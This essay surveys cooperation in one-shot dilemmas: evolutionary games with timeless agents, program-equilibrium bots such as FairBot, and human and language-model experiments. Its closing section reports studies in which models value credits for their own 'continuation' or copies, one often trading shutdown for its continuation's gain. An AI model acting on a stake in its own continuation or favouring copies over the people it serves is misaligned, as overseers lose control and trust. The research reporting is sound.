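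The two explanations imply different choices in the last generation. Suppose two timeless agents meet a DefectBot and no games will follow. If they want as many descendants as possible, they should cooperate and have 3 children each, although the DefectBot will have 8. If they want the largest share of the final population, they should defect so that everyone has 2. Caring about the future makes no difference here. Wedrifid accepted that either change of goal would let timeless agents win orthonormal's game, but argued that some simple variants would require both.

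Orthonormal partly agreed. A footnote to the follow-up says that the puzzle arises only because the payoffs are children. If Omega handed out something else the agents valued, such as money, letting a DefectBot profit would be the best choice in the long run too, because its larger payoff would not cause the timeless agents to meet more DefectBots later.

Wedrifid's explanation seems the more general of the two, because it covers both the short-sighted agents and the last generation. In both cases, the agents do well by the standard they were given but badly by the standard that determines which agents take over. Neither explanation reveals a mistake in how the timeless agents reason about a single game.

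### When a policy determines whom you meet

Douglas Knight, another commenter, found a mistake in orthonormal's solution, which assumed that an agent who cares only about its own children can treat its game in isolation. Omega picks one trio after another, and the children of earlier players are already in the population when it picks the next. An agent's likely partners therefore depend on what the other timeless agents did while it was waiting. Since all timeless agents follow the same policy, even one that doesn't care about its grandchildren has a reason to prefer a policy that keeps DefectBots rare.

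Suppose a large population is evenly split between timeless agents and DefectBots, and Omega returns the children immediately after each game. If timeless agents cooperate with any partner of their kind, the population stays evenly split, and each original timeless agent has 3.5 children on average. If they cooperate only in all-timeless games, DefectBots become rarer while many of the original agents are still waiting to play. The original timeless agents then have about 3 children each if they play early and nearly 6 if they play late, for an average of about 4.4. The second policy is therefore better even for agents who care only about their own children.

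Knight suggested that the answer would change if Omega made everyone play once before adding any children. All of an agent's partners would then come from the original population, whatever policy the timeless agents followed. Excluding DefectBots would lower the average number of children from 3.5 to 3, so shortsighted agents would let the DefectBots profit, as orthonormal had said.

The right policy may also depend on how agents feel about risk. In a variant that Knight described, defecting always produces one child, but the number of children from cooperating rises with the number of games already played. If everyone cooperates, the population grows so quickly that Omega may never pick some of the agents. Sufficiently cautious agents would all defect, even with no DefectBots present, because they would prefer one guaranteed child to a chance of many and a risk of none.

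Orthonormal accepted that the simple calculation was not enough and compared the problem to Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent in a game with one timeless partner and one DefectBot is like the passenger who has already reached town. Its partners are now settled, and cooperating will get it 3 children instead of 2. It has a reason to defect only if it keeps to the policy that looked best before Omega picked it. A UDT agent would keep to that policy, but Orthonormal was less sure that TDT agents would, particularly in the first games, where the players give something up and only agents who play later benefit.

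Knight's correction therefore makes the result a weaker objection to UDT than to TDT. A UDT agent who doesn't know when Omega will pick it should count the effect of its policy on the population. In the evenly split case, this leads it to exclude DefectBots. The free riding returns if each generation plays all its games before any children arrive.

### Why no program wins in every population

Every program does badly in some population. One commenter proved this with two kinds of CliqueBot, A and B, each of which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. In a population that is almost entirely A, an A nearly always meets two other A's and has 6 children. Any other program nearly always meets two A's, which defect against it, so it has at most 2. The same is true of B in a population that is almost entirely B. No program can be a copy of both A and B, so every program does badly in at least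 one of these populations.

For some populations, there is no best program to send in. The same commenter described a program that draws a random number, finds the largest whole number in the other player's code, and cooperates if that number is greater than the random one. Because there is no largest whole number, a newcomer can always raise its chances of getting cooperation by including a larger one.

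A decision theory can't be expected to win everywhere, so losing in one population is not enough to condemn it. But this defense works better for populations with CliqueBots than for those with DefectBots. CliqueBots reward players for having particular code, whatever those players do, which seems to be the kind of unfairness that Yudkowsky and Soares exclude when they compare theories. DefectBots treat every player alike, and timeless agents still don't drive them out of the population.

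### What evolutionary success shows about rational choice

Natural selection compares the average success of cooperators and defectors, and evidential decision theory (EDT) makes the same comparison between two possible acts. Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, argues that Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, a founding work of EDT, provides the right framework for evolutionary games in which encounters are correlated. In two-player dilemmas in the giving form, let c be the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and a the chance that a defector's partner defects. Cooperators have more children than defectors when (a + c − 1) × b > d, which is also EDT's condition for cooperating in a single game.

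Orthonormal's game fits this pattern, although Omega picks the players at random. When the population is evenly split between timeless agents and DefectBots, a timeless agent averages one cooperating partner per game, and a DefectBot averages 0.5. That difference is worth 1.5 children per game to the timeless agent. But it cooperates in three quarters of its games and gives up 2 children each time, an average loss of 1.5. The two kinds therefore do equally well.

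Causalists can reply, as they do to "why ain'cha rich?", that cooperators spread because they have better partners, but that each cooperator would have had 2 more children by defecting with the same partners. Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* examines how evolution sometimes supports rational choice and sometimes doesn't.

For a single organism dealing with its surroundings, the two can agree closely. *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* considers organisms that receive a signal from their environment and then act. The policy that produces the most offspring on average responds to each signal with the act that has the highest expected output given that signal. An organism with this policy behaves as if it updated its beliefs and maximized expected value.

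A timeless agent that meets one of its own kind and one DefectBot seems to choose the best response to its partners' code, which is to cooperate and have 3 children instead of 2. But cooperating also gives the DefectBot 6 more children, who compete for a share of the population and may become the partners of other timeless agents. A policy that gets the most from every encounter can therefore lose population share to one that gets less.

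Selection can also change what agents want without changing how they reason. *Dynamically Stable Preferences* (Norman 2004) models a population of fully rational players whose preferences evolve. The preferences of timeless agents could evolve too. Suppose each of them counted every child of a DefectBot as a loss of w of its own children. An agent with one timeless partner and one DefectBot would then value cooperating at 3 − 8w and defecting at 2 − 2w, so it would defect if w were greater than 1/6. A population of timeless agents with this mild dislike of DefectBots would crowd them out without any change to its decision theory. Evolutionary success is therefore evidence about goals and reasoning combined, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

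*Time's Arrow Greater Than Decision Theory* proposes basing a theory of rational agency on an idealized notion of what natural selection favors. It argues that selection might produce agents who follow CDT, but grants that such agents may lose out in settings with Newcomb-like problems. Using selection as the standard of rationality would give decision theorists something to measure, if they could agree on which populations and payoffs to use. In orthonormal's game, timeless agents survive alongside DefectBots when defecting is worth 2 and displace them when it is worth 4. But when defecting is worth 2, timeless agents lose to CliqueBots, even though a CliqueBot doesn't weigh consequences and only checks whether the other players' code matches its own.

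## Can players who read each other's programs exclude free riders?

A CliqueBot excludes free riders by checking whether the other players' code matches its own. Orthonormal asked how such programs fare in a population. Game theorists have mostly asked which program a self-interested player should write, given what the others write. In the games they study, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. The programs read one another's code, and each then cooperates or defects for its player.

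### Program equilibrium

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) calls a set of programs a program equilibrium if no player could get more by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. This is a Nash equilibrium with programs in place of moves. For the two-player dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes the program "if the other program is the same as this one, cooperate; otherwise defect", which is a two-player CliqueBot.

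With payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, two players who submit this program get 5 each. If you submit anything else, the other player's program defects and you get at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, which it is not in the ordinary game.

Causal theorists can accept this result. The dominance argument for defecting assumes that your choice has no effect on the other player's move. Here, the other player's program reads yours before it moves, so your choice of program causally affects that move, and a CDT agent has to take that effect into account.

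Three CliqueBots are also an equilibrium of the three-player dilemma with b = 3 and d = 2, because a player who switches to a DefectBot gets 2 instead of 6.

This program's weakness is that it recognizes only exact copies of itself. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described it in the 1980s, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) note in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. But Howard wrote it in the programming language BASIC, while McAfee used a formula from mathematical logic, as LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. Howard's and McAfee's versions would therefore have defected against each other.

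Much smaller differences have the same effect. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to the code, which doesn't change how the program runs. Players could agree on the exact text or give their programs a list of other programs to accept, but either would require them to know about each other in advance.

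### Proving that the other player will cooperate

A program would be less fragile if it responded to what the other program does rather than to how its code is written. It could run the other program and copy its move. But if both programs do this, each run starts another, and neither program ever finishes.

Barasz and colleagues avoid this with a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express statements about what programs do. If these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

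The outcome is harder to predict when two FairBots meet, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their code. Vladimir Slepnev used Löb's theorem, a result in logic, to prove that they cooperate. According to the theorem, if a system of axioms that includes Peano arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S.

Suppose Ann and Ben each submit a FairBot. The argument goes like this:

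1. If it is provable that Ben's program cooperates, Ann's program will find a proof and cooperate.
2. If it is provable that Ann's program cooperates, Ben's program will find a proof and cooperate.
3. So if "both programs cooperate" is provable, both programs cooperate.
4. Peano arithmetic can prove step 3, because it follows from the programs' code.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "both programs cooperate".
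6. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The argument still works if Ann's and Ben's programs have different code or are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they use different axioms.

Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that check only proofs up to a certain length, and two such FairBots still cooperate if their limits are high enough.

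FairBot needs a proof to cooperate, and requiring a proof to defect instead changes the outcome. A reversed program defects if it can prove that the other program will defect, and otherwise cooperates. By the same argument, two of these defect against each other. Duclaux and colleagues recently settled what happens when this program meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. Since FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, FairBot defects and the reversed program cooperates.

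### Should a program exploit unconditional cooperators?

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, so it gets 5 when it could get 6 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, to avoid this loss. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets 6.

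FairBot passes that test only if PrudentBot can prove that FairBot won't find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot's proof has to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove about itself. PrudentBot therefore uses a stronger set of axioms for the second test.

The table shows what each program gets against five opponents.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
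|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot gets** | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot gets** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| **PrudentBot gets** | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Limits on proof length cause more trouble for PrudentBot than for FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof that a search fails can be longer than the longest proof the search would check. How much longer is an open question, and the outcomes of some games between programs depend on the answer.

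Barasz and colleagues argue that people exploit CooperateBots all the time, though doing so may seem unkind. For example, someone with a cold could stay at home or go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma against a CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate with the virus by going out.

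Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting CooperateBot is wise if a strategic thinker submitted it. In a podcast interview (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld imagines a player who picks a program at random from a list. CooperateBot comes first, and each later program cooperates only if you would cooperate with the one before it. If you defect against CooperateBot, you lose the next program's cooperation, so you may do better to cooperate with all of them.

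### Simulating the other player

Proofs about a complicated program may be impossible to find in practice. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) returns to simulating the other program, with a small change so that the simulation ends. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

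When two of these programs meet, one simulates the other, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain by cooperating outright, and every earlier program in the chain then copies that move, so both players always cooperate. If ε is 5%, each program's chain contains 19 simulations on average.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. For the program, the earlier rounds take place only in simulation.

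If you switch to a program that defects with probability q, the other program defects with probability (1 − ε)q. With payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, you gain q on average from defecting and lose 5(1 − ε)q from the other program's response, so switching lowers your average payoff if ε is below 0.8. Free riders also get less when ε is lower. When ε is 5%, DefectBot gets 1.25 on average, compared with 1 against FairBot.

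*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld 2022) shows that players often don't need to agree on one of these methods. Suppose Ann's program simulates its opponent in this way, and Ben's cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will too". Ann's program either cooperates outright or does what Ben's program does, so Ben's program can prove this and cooperates, and Ann's then cooperates too.

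### Two conditions for cooperating with two others

With three players, a program's author has to decide how many of the others must cooperate. Two simple extensions of FairBot make different choices:

- **AllBot** cooperates if it can prove that both other players will cooperate.
- **AnyBot** cooperates if it can prove that at least one other player will cooperate.

Three AllBots cooperate, for almost the same reason that two FairBots do. If "all three cooperate" is provable, each AllBot finds a proof that the other two cooperate, and so cooperates. By Löb's theorem, "all three cooperate" is therefore provable. The same argument works for three AnyBots.

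AllBots and AnyBots differ when one player submits a DefectBot. Two AllBots can't prove that the DefectBot will cooperate, so they defect and everyone gets 2. Two AnyBots can each prove that the other cooperates, so they cooperate and get 3 each, while the DefectBot gets 8. AnyBots therefore act like the timeless agents in orthonormal's game. AllBots defect when another player is a defector, as CliqueBots do, but unlike CliqueBots they can cooperate with programs whose code is different from theirs.

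The table shows which combinations are program equilibria when b = 3 and d = 2.

| Programs submitted | Payoffs | Is it an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Three AllBots | 6, 6, 6 | Yes |
| Two AllBots and an AnyBot | 6, 6, 6 | Yes |
| An AllBot and two AnyBots | 6, 6, 6 | No, because the player with the AllBot could get 8 with a DefectBot |
| Three AnyBots | 6, 6, 6 | No, because any player could get 8 with a DefectBot |
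| Two AnyBots and a DefectBot | 3, 3, 8 | Yes |
| Two AllBots and a DefectBot | 2, 2, 2 | No, because the player with the DefectBot could get 6 with an AllBot |
| Three DefectBots | 2, 2, 2 | Yes |

One AllBot is not enough to protect cooperation. It deters the other two players from defecting, but nothing deters the player who submitted it.

Free riding can also be an equilibrium. If Ann and Ben submit AnyBots and you submit a DefectBot, you already have the highest payoff in the game. Ann can't gain by switching to a program that defects, because Ben's AnyBot would then defect too and she would get 2 instead of 3.

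PrudentBot's approach is less useful with three players. As in orthonormal's game, two conditional cooperators who meet a CooperateBot get more if they both cooperate than if they both exploit it. A player who defects against the CooperateBot also defects against the other conditional cooperator, and so gains only if that other player would cooperate anyway.

Barasz and colleagues left games with more than two players as an open problem. They thought agreement would be harder in games such as dividing a prize by majority vote, where many coalitions and splits are possible. The three-player dilemma is easier because universal cooperation is an obvious outcome for every player to try to prove.

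### Simulating two players

Simulation is harder to extend to three players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that if each program simulates both of the others, the process may never finish. Each simulation usually starts two more, so their number can grow faster than the random stops can end them. If ε is 5%, the chance that the process ever finishes is at most 5.3%.

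A simple solution in the three-player dilemma is for each program to cooperate outright with probability ε, and otherwise to pick one of the other players at random, simulate that player and copy its move. Each program starts at most one simulation itself, so the process ends.

Suppose two such programs meet a DefectBot, and let p be the probability that each of them defects. A program that simulates someone has an equal chance of picking the DefectBot, which always defects, or the other copier, which defects with probability p. So

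p = (1 − ε) × (½ + ½p)

which gives p = (1 − ε) / (1 + ε). If ε is 5%, each copier defects about 90% of the time, and the DefectBot gets about 2.57 instead of the 8 it would get from two cooperators. With b = 3 and d = 2, no player can gain by switching from the copying program as long as ε is at most 1/2. In Cooper and colleagues' own example, where b and d are equal, the limit is 1/3.

This method works because the copiers don't need to know who defected first. They can punish only by defecting, which hurts both other players. In some games, a player can punish one particular opponent and so needs to know which one to blame. Simulating Ann and seeing her defect may not settle this, because she may only be responding to a defection by Ben.

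Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it moves without simulating anyone. Otherwise, it simulates all the players, including itself, with one or more numbers removed from the start of the sequence. Every simulation has a lower count than the program that started it, so the process has to end. The program can then search the whole simulated history of play to find who defected first.

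Cooper and colleagues prove that, with shared random numbers, these programs can achieve any set of average payoffs in equilibrium if some combination of moves, possibly chosen at random, produces it and each player gets more than the others could limit them to by punishing them.

Without shared random numbers, this is no longer true of every game. In one of their examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, they prevent this and everyone gets 9, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

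Suppose one pirate defects three quarters of the time. The other two programs each detect this independently, in at most three quarters of cases, so often only one of them hires a lawyer. The defector averages 10.75, which is more than 10. Punishing the defector by defecting works no better. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition about when the programs halt, programs that rely only on simulation can't keep all three pirates cooperating in equilibrium.

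The three-player dilemma doesn't have this problem, because each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on only one player's move. A defector loses 3 for each opponent who responds, whether or not the other opponent also responds. Cooper and colleagues prove that in games of this kind, programs without shared random numbers can support every outcome in which players choose their moves independently and each gets more than the others could limit them to.

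### Too many equilibria

This flexibility makes it hard to predict which equilibrium the players will reach. Tennenholtz had already proved a similar result for programs that compare code, in games with any number of players. In the three-player dilemma, the others can limit you to a payoff of 2 by defecting, so any outcome that gives everyone at least 2 is possible in equilibrium, provided that the players choose their moves independently. For example, two players might always cooperate while the third cooperates half the time, for average payoffs of 4.5, 4.5 and 7. This arrangement is stable if all three submit the same program, which follows the arrangement when the programs match and defects otherwise.

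One way to narrow the choice is to require that no group of players could all gain by changing their programs together. Barasz and colleagues credit Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz with showing in 2009 how cooperation in many-player dilemmas can withstand coalitions of defectors.

Three AllBots pass this test. If two players switch together and either of them defects, the remaining AllBot defects too. The two who switched then get at most 2 each if both defect, or 5 and 0 if only one does. Three DefectBots fail the test, because all three players would gain by switching to AllBots.

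But a group of two AnyBots and a DefectBot is also safe from coalitions. The free rider can't do better than 8, so it would gain nothing by joining a coalition. The other two can't both get more than 3 while the free rider defects. Safety from coalitions therefore rules out universal defection but not free riding.

Equilibrium also does not distinguish fragile programs from robust ones. A pair of CliqueBots is an equilibrium, and so is a pair of FairBots, although only FairBots can cooperate with programs written differently from their own. Oesterheld told Filan that robustness is still an intuitive idea in this field, without a formal definition like the one for Nash equilibrium.

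Even with only two players and eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues found a partly cooperative equilibrium as well as fully cooperative ones and mutual defection. In the partly cooperative one, the players choose at random among three programs and both cooperate 11/18 of the time. A length-limited version of FairBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

They also studied players who can see only part of each other's programs. If players can always change what their program does without the other side noticing, cooperation is no more stable than in the ordinary dilemma. This is why reading code doesn't help in games like Dai's, where nobody knows who they are facing.

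In the experiments, cooperation appeared suddenly as visibility increased. In one set of simulations, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure of facing an opponent they would cooperate with. When the available information removed 47% of a player's uncertainty about the opponent's program, both players defected in every equilibrium. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full visibility.

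### Which program should a player submit?

FairBots, like CliqueBots, follow fixed rules, and the players who submit them have to decide whether those rules are good. Their decision depends on their beliefs about the other programs and, in some cases, on their decision theory.

Suppose you follow CDT and think that Ann and Ben will both submit AllBots with probability p, and will otherwise both submit AnyBots. Submitting an AllBot gets you 6 in either case. A DefectBot gets you 2 against AllBots and 8 against AnyBots, for an average of 8 − 6p. You should therefore cooperate by submitting the AllBot if p is above 1/3, and free ride by submitting the DefectBot if p is below 1/3.

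If all three of you are copies, then under EDT, FDT and UDT you compare the outcomes of everyone submitting the same program. You get 6 with three AllBots, three AnyBots or three CooperateBots, so these theories give you no reason to prefer the program that excludes free riders.

You and Ann have a reason to submit AllBots instead of AnyBots if only Ann is your copy and Ben tries to guess which program the two of you will submit. If he expects AnyBots, he will submit a DefectBot, and you and Ann will get 3 each. If he expects AllBots, his best response is a program that cooperates, which gets all of you 6. But he might submit a DefectBot anyway, leaving you with 2. If he cooperates with probability c when you and Ann submit AllBots, you get 2 + 4c on average, which is more than the 3 you get with AnyBots if c is above 1/4.

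An AllBot follows its rule even if Ben has submitted a DefectBot and you and Ann would do better to cooperate. An agent that reads the code before choosing its best response has a reason to behave like an AnyBot instead. A UDT agent could keep following the AllBot rule after reading Ben's code, but it would adopt the rule only if it expected it to make free riders less common.

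## How do people and language models choose when the other player resembles them?

Someone who cooperates in a one-shot dilemma may be treating their own move as evidence about the other player's. They may also be kind, confused or worried about their reputation. To tell these reasons apart, an experimenter has to change something that affects only one of them.

### People who know the other player's move

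Evidential reasoning gives you a reason to cooperate only while you don't know what the other player has done. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, had students play a series of one-shot dilemmas, each against a different person. The students learned the other player's move before choosing in some games but not in others.

| What the student knew | How often they cooperated |
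|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other player's move | 37% |

According to the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, if you would choose the same act whichever of two facts you learned, you should also choose it without knowing which is true. This is a general form of the dominance argument. The first two rows add up to 19%, so at least 81% of the time the students would have defected whatever they learned about the other player's choice. If they had followed Savage's principle, they would have cooperated at most 19% of the time when they didn't know that choice, but they cooperated about twice as often.

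An evidential reasoner who thought the other player was similar enough to them could behave this way on purpose.

Shafir and Tversky gave a less flattering explanation for choices in both the dilemma and Newcomb's problem, arguing that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through what they would do in each case. Their companion paper, *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), supports this, because people followed the sure-thing principle once they were aware of what they would prefer under each outcome. A reminder of these preferences shouldn't change an evidential reasoner's mind, because they already know they would defect in both cases. But the companion paper is mainly about gambles, so it is weaker evidence about dilemmas. A more direct test would vary how alike the players believed they were.

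The results also show little sign of updateless reasoning. A UDT player who expected to face a copy would cooperate after seeing the other cooperate. Only 16% of choices fit this, and a wish to return a favor would explain them equally well.

### Hofstadter's twenty friends

Hofstadter tried to make the players' similarity hard to miss in the 1983 game with twenty friends. He told them that they were all about equally bright, that they should try to get as much money as possible rather than beat each other, and that they shouldn't consult anyone. Each friend's move counted in nineteen pairings, which paid $5, $3, $1 or $0, so each would get $57 if they all cooperated and $19 if they all defected.

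Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated. Each defector got 6 × $5 + 13 × $1 = $43, and each cooperator got 5 × $3 = $15.

The defectors mostly gave causal reasons. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the choice but concluded that it would not affect anyone else's, so he could treat the others' moves as already fixed. Martin Gardner compared the game to Newcomb's problem and defected with regret. Hofstadter complained that some friends cooperated for the wrong reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett cooperated because he would rather be cheated than cheat, Charles Brenner because he didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan because of a coin toss.

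Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's argument. Buresh felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that the others felt the same, and predicted six or seven cooperators, which was almost exactly right. Buresh then took that number as fixed, calculated that defecting would pay more, and defected. Buresh used an inclination to cooperate as evidence about the others, but compared the two moves as a causalist would.

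Even an evidential reasoner might have defected in this game. Suppose you think every proportion of cooperators among the friends, from 0 to 100%, is equally likely. Your estimate of the chance that any other friend cooperates then rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if you cooperate and falls to 1/3 if you defect. Either way, the chance that another friend makes the same choice as you is 2/3, but with these payoffs it must exceed 0.714 for cooperating to be the better choice. The expected value is $38 for cooperating and about $44 for defecting.

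*Hofstadter's Superrationality* argues that you should think of yourself as choosing only for the players who reason about the game in this reflexive way. If the others all defect, each of the k reflexive players gains $2 × (k − 1) when they all cooperate and loses $1 for each of the 20 − k others, so cooperating pays only if at least eight of the twenty players reason this way. The essay concludes that defecting was correct because none of Hofstadter's friends reasoned this way.

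Thinking that others resemble you can also make cooperation harder. Bob Wolf, a mathematician who favored defecting, described a game in which twenty people each sit alone with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. A player who hesitates has reason to expect that similar players are hesitating too. Holding back has the higher expected value only if each of the others has less than about an 11% chance of pushing, so a small shared doubt can lead everyone to push.

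### What language models say about decision theory

Exact copies are rare among people but common among language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company can run many instances of a model with the same weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and the same prompt.

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues released DTBench, a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems that tests competence and attitude separately. Competence questions, such as what EDT recommends in a given case, have answers that all decision theorists accept. They disagree about attitude questions, such as whether to follow that recommendation, so a model can understand EDT perfectly and still reject it. On 130 of the attitude questions, researchers can score an answer as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither.

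Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models tended to favor EDT. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that Anthropic found the same pattern when evaluating its model Claude Opus 4.7. This pattern doesn't show that better reasoning leads to EDT, since the models may also have learned from different texts.

Agreement with EDT on these questions may also reflect support for another theory that gives the same answers, such as FDT. When researchers asked which decision theory is correct, without listing options, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT all 100 times.

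### Telling models how similar they are

A model's statements about decision theory may not match its choices in a game. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a one-shot dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and told them to maximize their own points. They also told each model how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage from 0 to 100, and collected ten responses at each level.

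| Model | How it responded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 | Always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but fell back to 0% at higher levels |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defected at every level |
| GPT-4o, an older model | Chose largely at random, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

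Without any information about similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

In many of their written explanations, the models treated the similarity percentage as the chance that the other player would copy their reasoning, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. If that chance is s, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. When Gemini used more reasoning, it switched sharply from defecting to cooperating at this point. When the researchers raised the benefit of cooperation so that the threshold fell to 20% or 10%, three of the models almost always cooperated once similarity reached a level somewhere between 10% and 30%.

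"60% similar" could also mean that the players make the same move 60% of the time. On that reading, EDT recommends defecting, because with these payoffs it favors cooperating only if the probability of matching moves exceeds 75%.

The models' explanations nearly always mentioned maximizing the model's own payoff and seldom mentioned the players' combined payoff, which suggests that the models were not cooperating out of kindness. Superrational reasoning became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of explanations. Even at 100% similarity, GPT-5.4 mini gave the causalist argument that both players will defect, since defecting is dominant and they reason alike.

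Some models responded to a similarity score even when it was not evidence of similarity. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when told that the score came from coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, but cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Wording also affected the models' choices. When the prompt described the players as a certain percentage "different" instead of "similar", Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference.

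Kundu and colleagues then calculated similarity scores from the models' answers to other questions and had the models play each other. When the score measured agreement on moral questions, the average payoff was 1.73, close to the 2 that full cooperation would give. When it measured agreement on a difficult exam, the average was 1.02. Models that agree about morality can still play differently, however. GPT-5.4 mini defects whatever the score, so it gets 3 when a high score leads its partner to cooperate, much as the causal agent profits in Dai's game.

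### Three or four players

The models cooperated less with three players than with two. In Kundu and colleagues' three-player public goods game, each player could keep 1 point or put it into a shared pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. Gemini contributed at high rates once similarity reached 60%. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Gemma contributed only at 100% similarity. Claude never contributed, and GPT-5.4 mini was already defecting in the two-player game.

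Kundu and colleagues suggest that a third player makes it less likely that everyone will cooperate. If each of the other two has a 50% chance of cooperating with you, they both do so only 25% of the time. But the chance that both cooperate shouldn't matter to an evidential reasoner here, because the game has the giving form. A contribution gives each other player 0.5 and reduces the contributor's own payoff by 0.5, so cooperating is better when each of the others' dependence is above 50%, as in the two-player game. Under EDT, all three players should contribute at 100% similarity, so DeepSeek's and Gemma's reluctance is hard to explain as a correct evidential calculation.

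Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four instances of the same model play a public goods game together. In each of twenty rounds, every player could contribute up to 10 points, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the players. The prompt described the other players as the same model in half of the games and as AI agents in the rest. The researchers ran 50 games for each combination of model, instructions and description.

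The effect of naming the other players depended on the model and its instructions:

- Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to put mutual benefit first, contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round when it knew it was playing itself.
- Qwen3, with instructions to maximize its own points, also contributed up to 2.5 points more.
- Llama 4, with the same selfish instructions, started defecting earlier and contributed less.
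- GPT-4o's contributions did not change significantly under any instructions.

Only seven of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant. The game was also repeated, so a model could have a causal reason to contribute early. In two-player versions, falsely telling models that they were playing themselves often made them contribute less.

None of these experiments had two copies play against a known defector, the case that lets defectors survive in orthonormal's game. Kundu and colleagues' payoffs would not be suitable for testing it, because if one of the three players defects, the other two get 1 point each whether they both contribute or both keep their points.

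### Predicting a copy or caring about it

A model might cooperate with a copy because it values what the copy gets. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tried to separate this from cooperation based on predicting the copy's behavior. They placed models in a simulated economy, where the models earned credits to pay their running costs and shut down if they ran out. Each model chose how to divide credits or tasks between itself and another model.

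The other model did not face the same choice, so this was not a prisoner's dilemma. A model that gave up credits could not have been treating its own generosity as evidence that the other would be generous in return.

GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for its own "continuation" as highly as credits for itself. It often agreed to shut down if this would give its continuation 10,000 extra credits. When Perrault and Wilder changed only the word "continuation" to "fork", it almost never agreed. Both descriptions said that the other model shared its whole history, so a fork should be just as easy to predict as a continuation. The difference suggests that the model's choice depended on how closely it identified with the other.

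In another version, Perrault and Wilder said they would run the simulation many times and judge the model by its average credits. This should have favored cooperating with predictable copies, but GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became less cooperative and mostly tried to get more credits for themselves. Claude Fable 5.1, which had been generous to almost everyone, now valued credits for its own copies more than credits for other models. This is some evidence that it was cooperating with those most likely to choose as it did.

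Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in wording can greatly alter how current models behave, so these results may not hold in other settings. The results also matter for interpreting experiments with dilemmas, because if a model values a copy's credits as much as its own, the two are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

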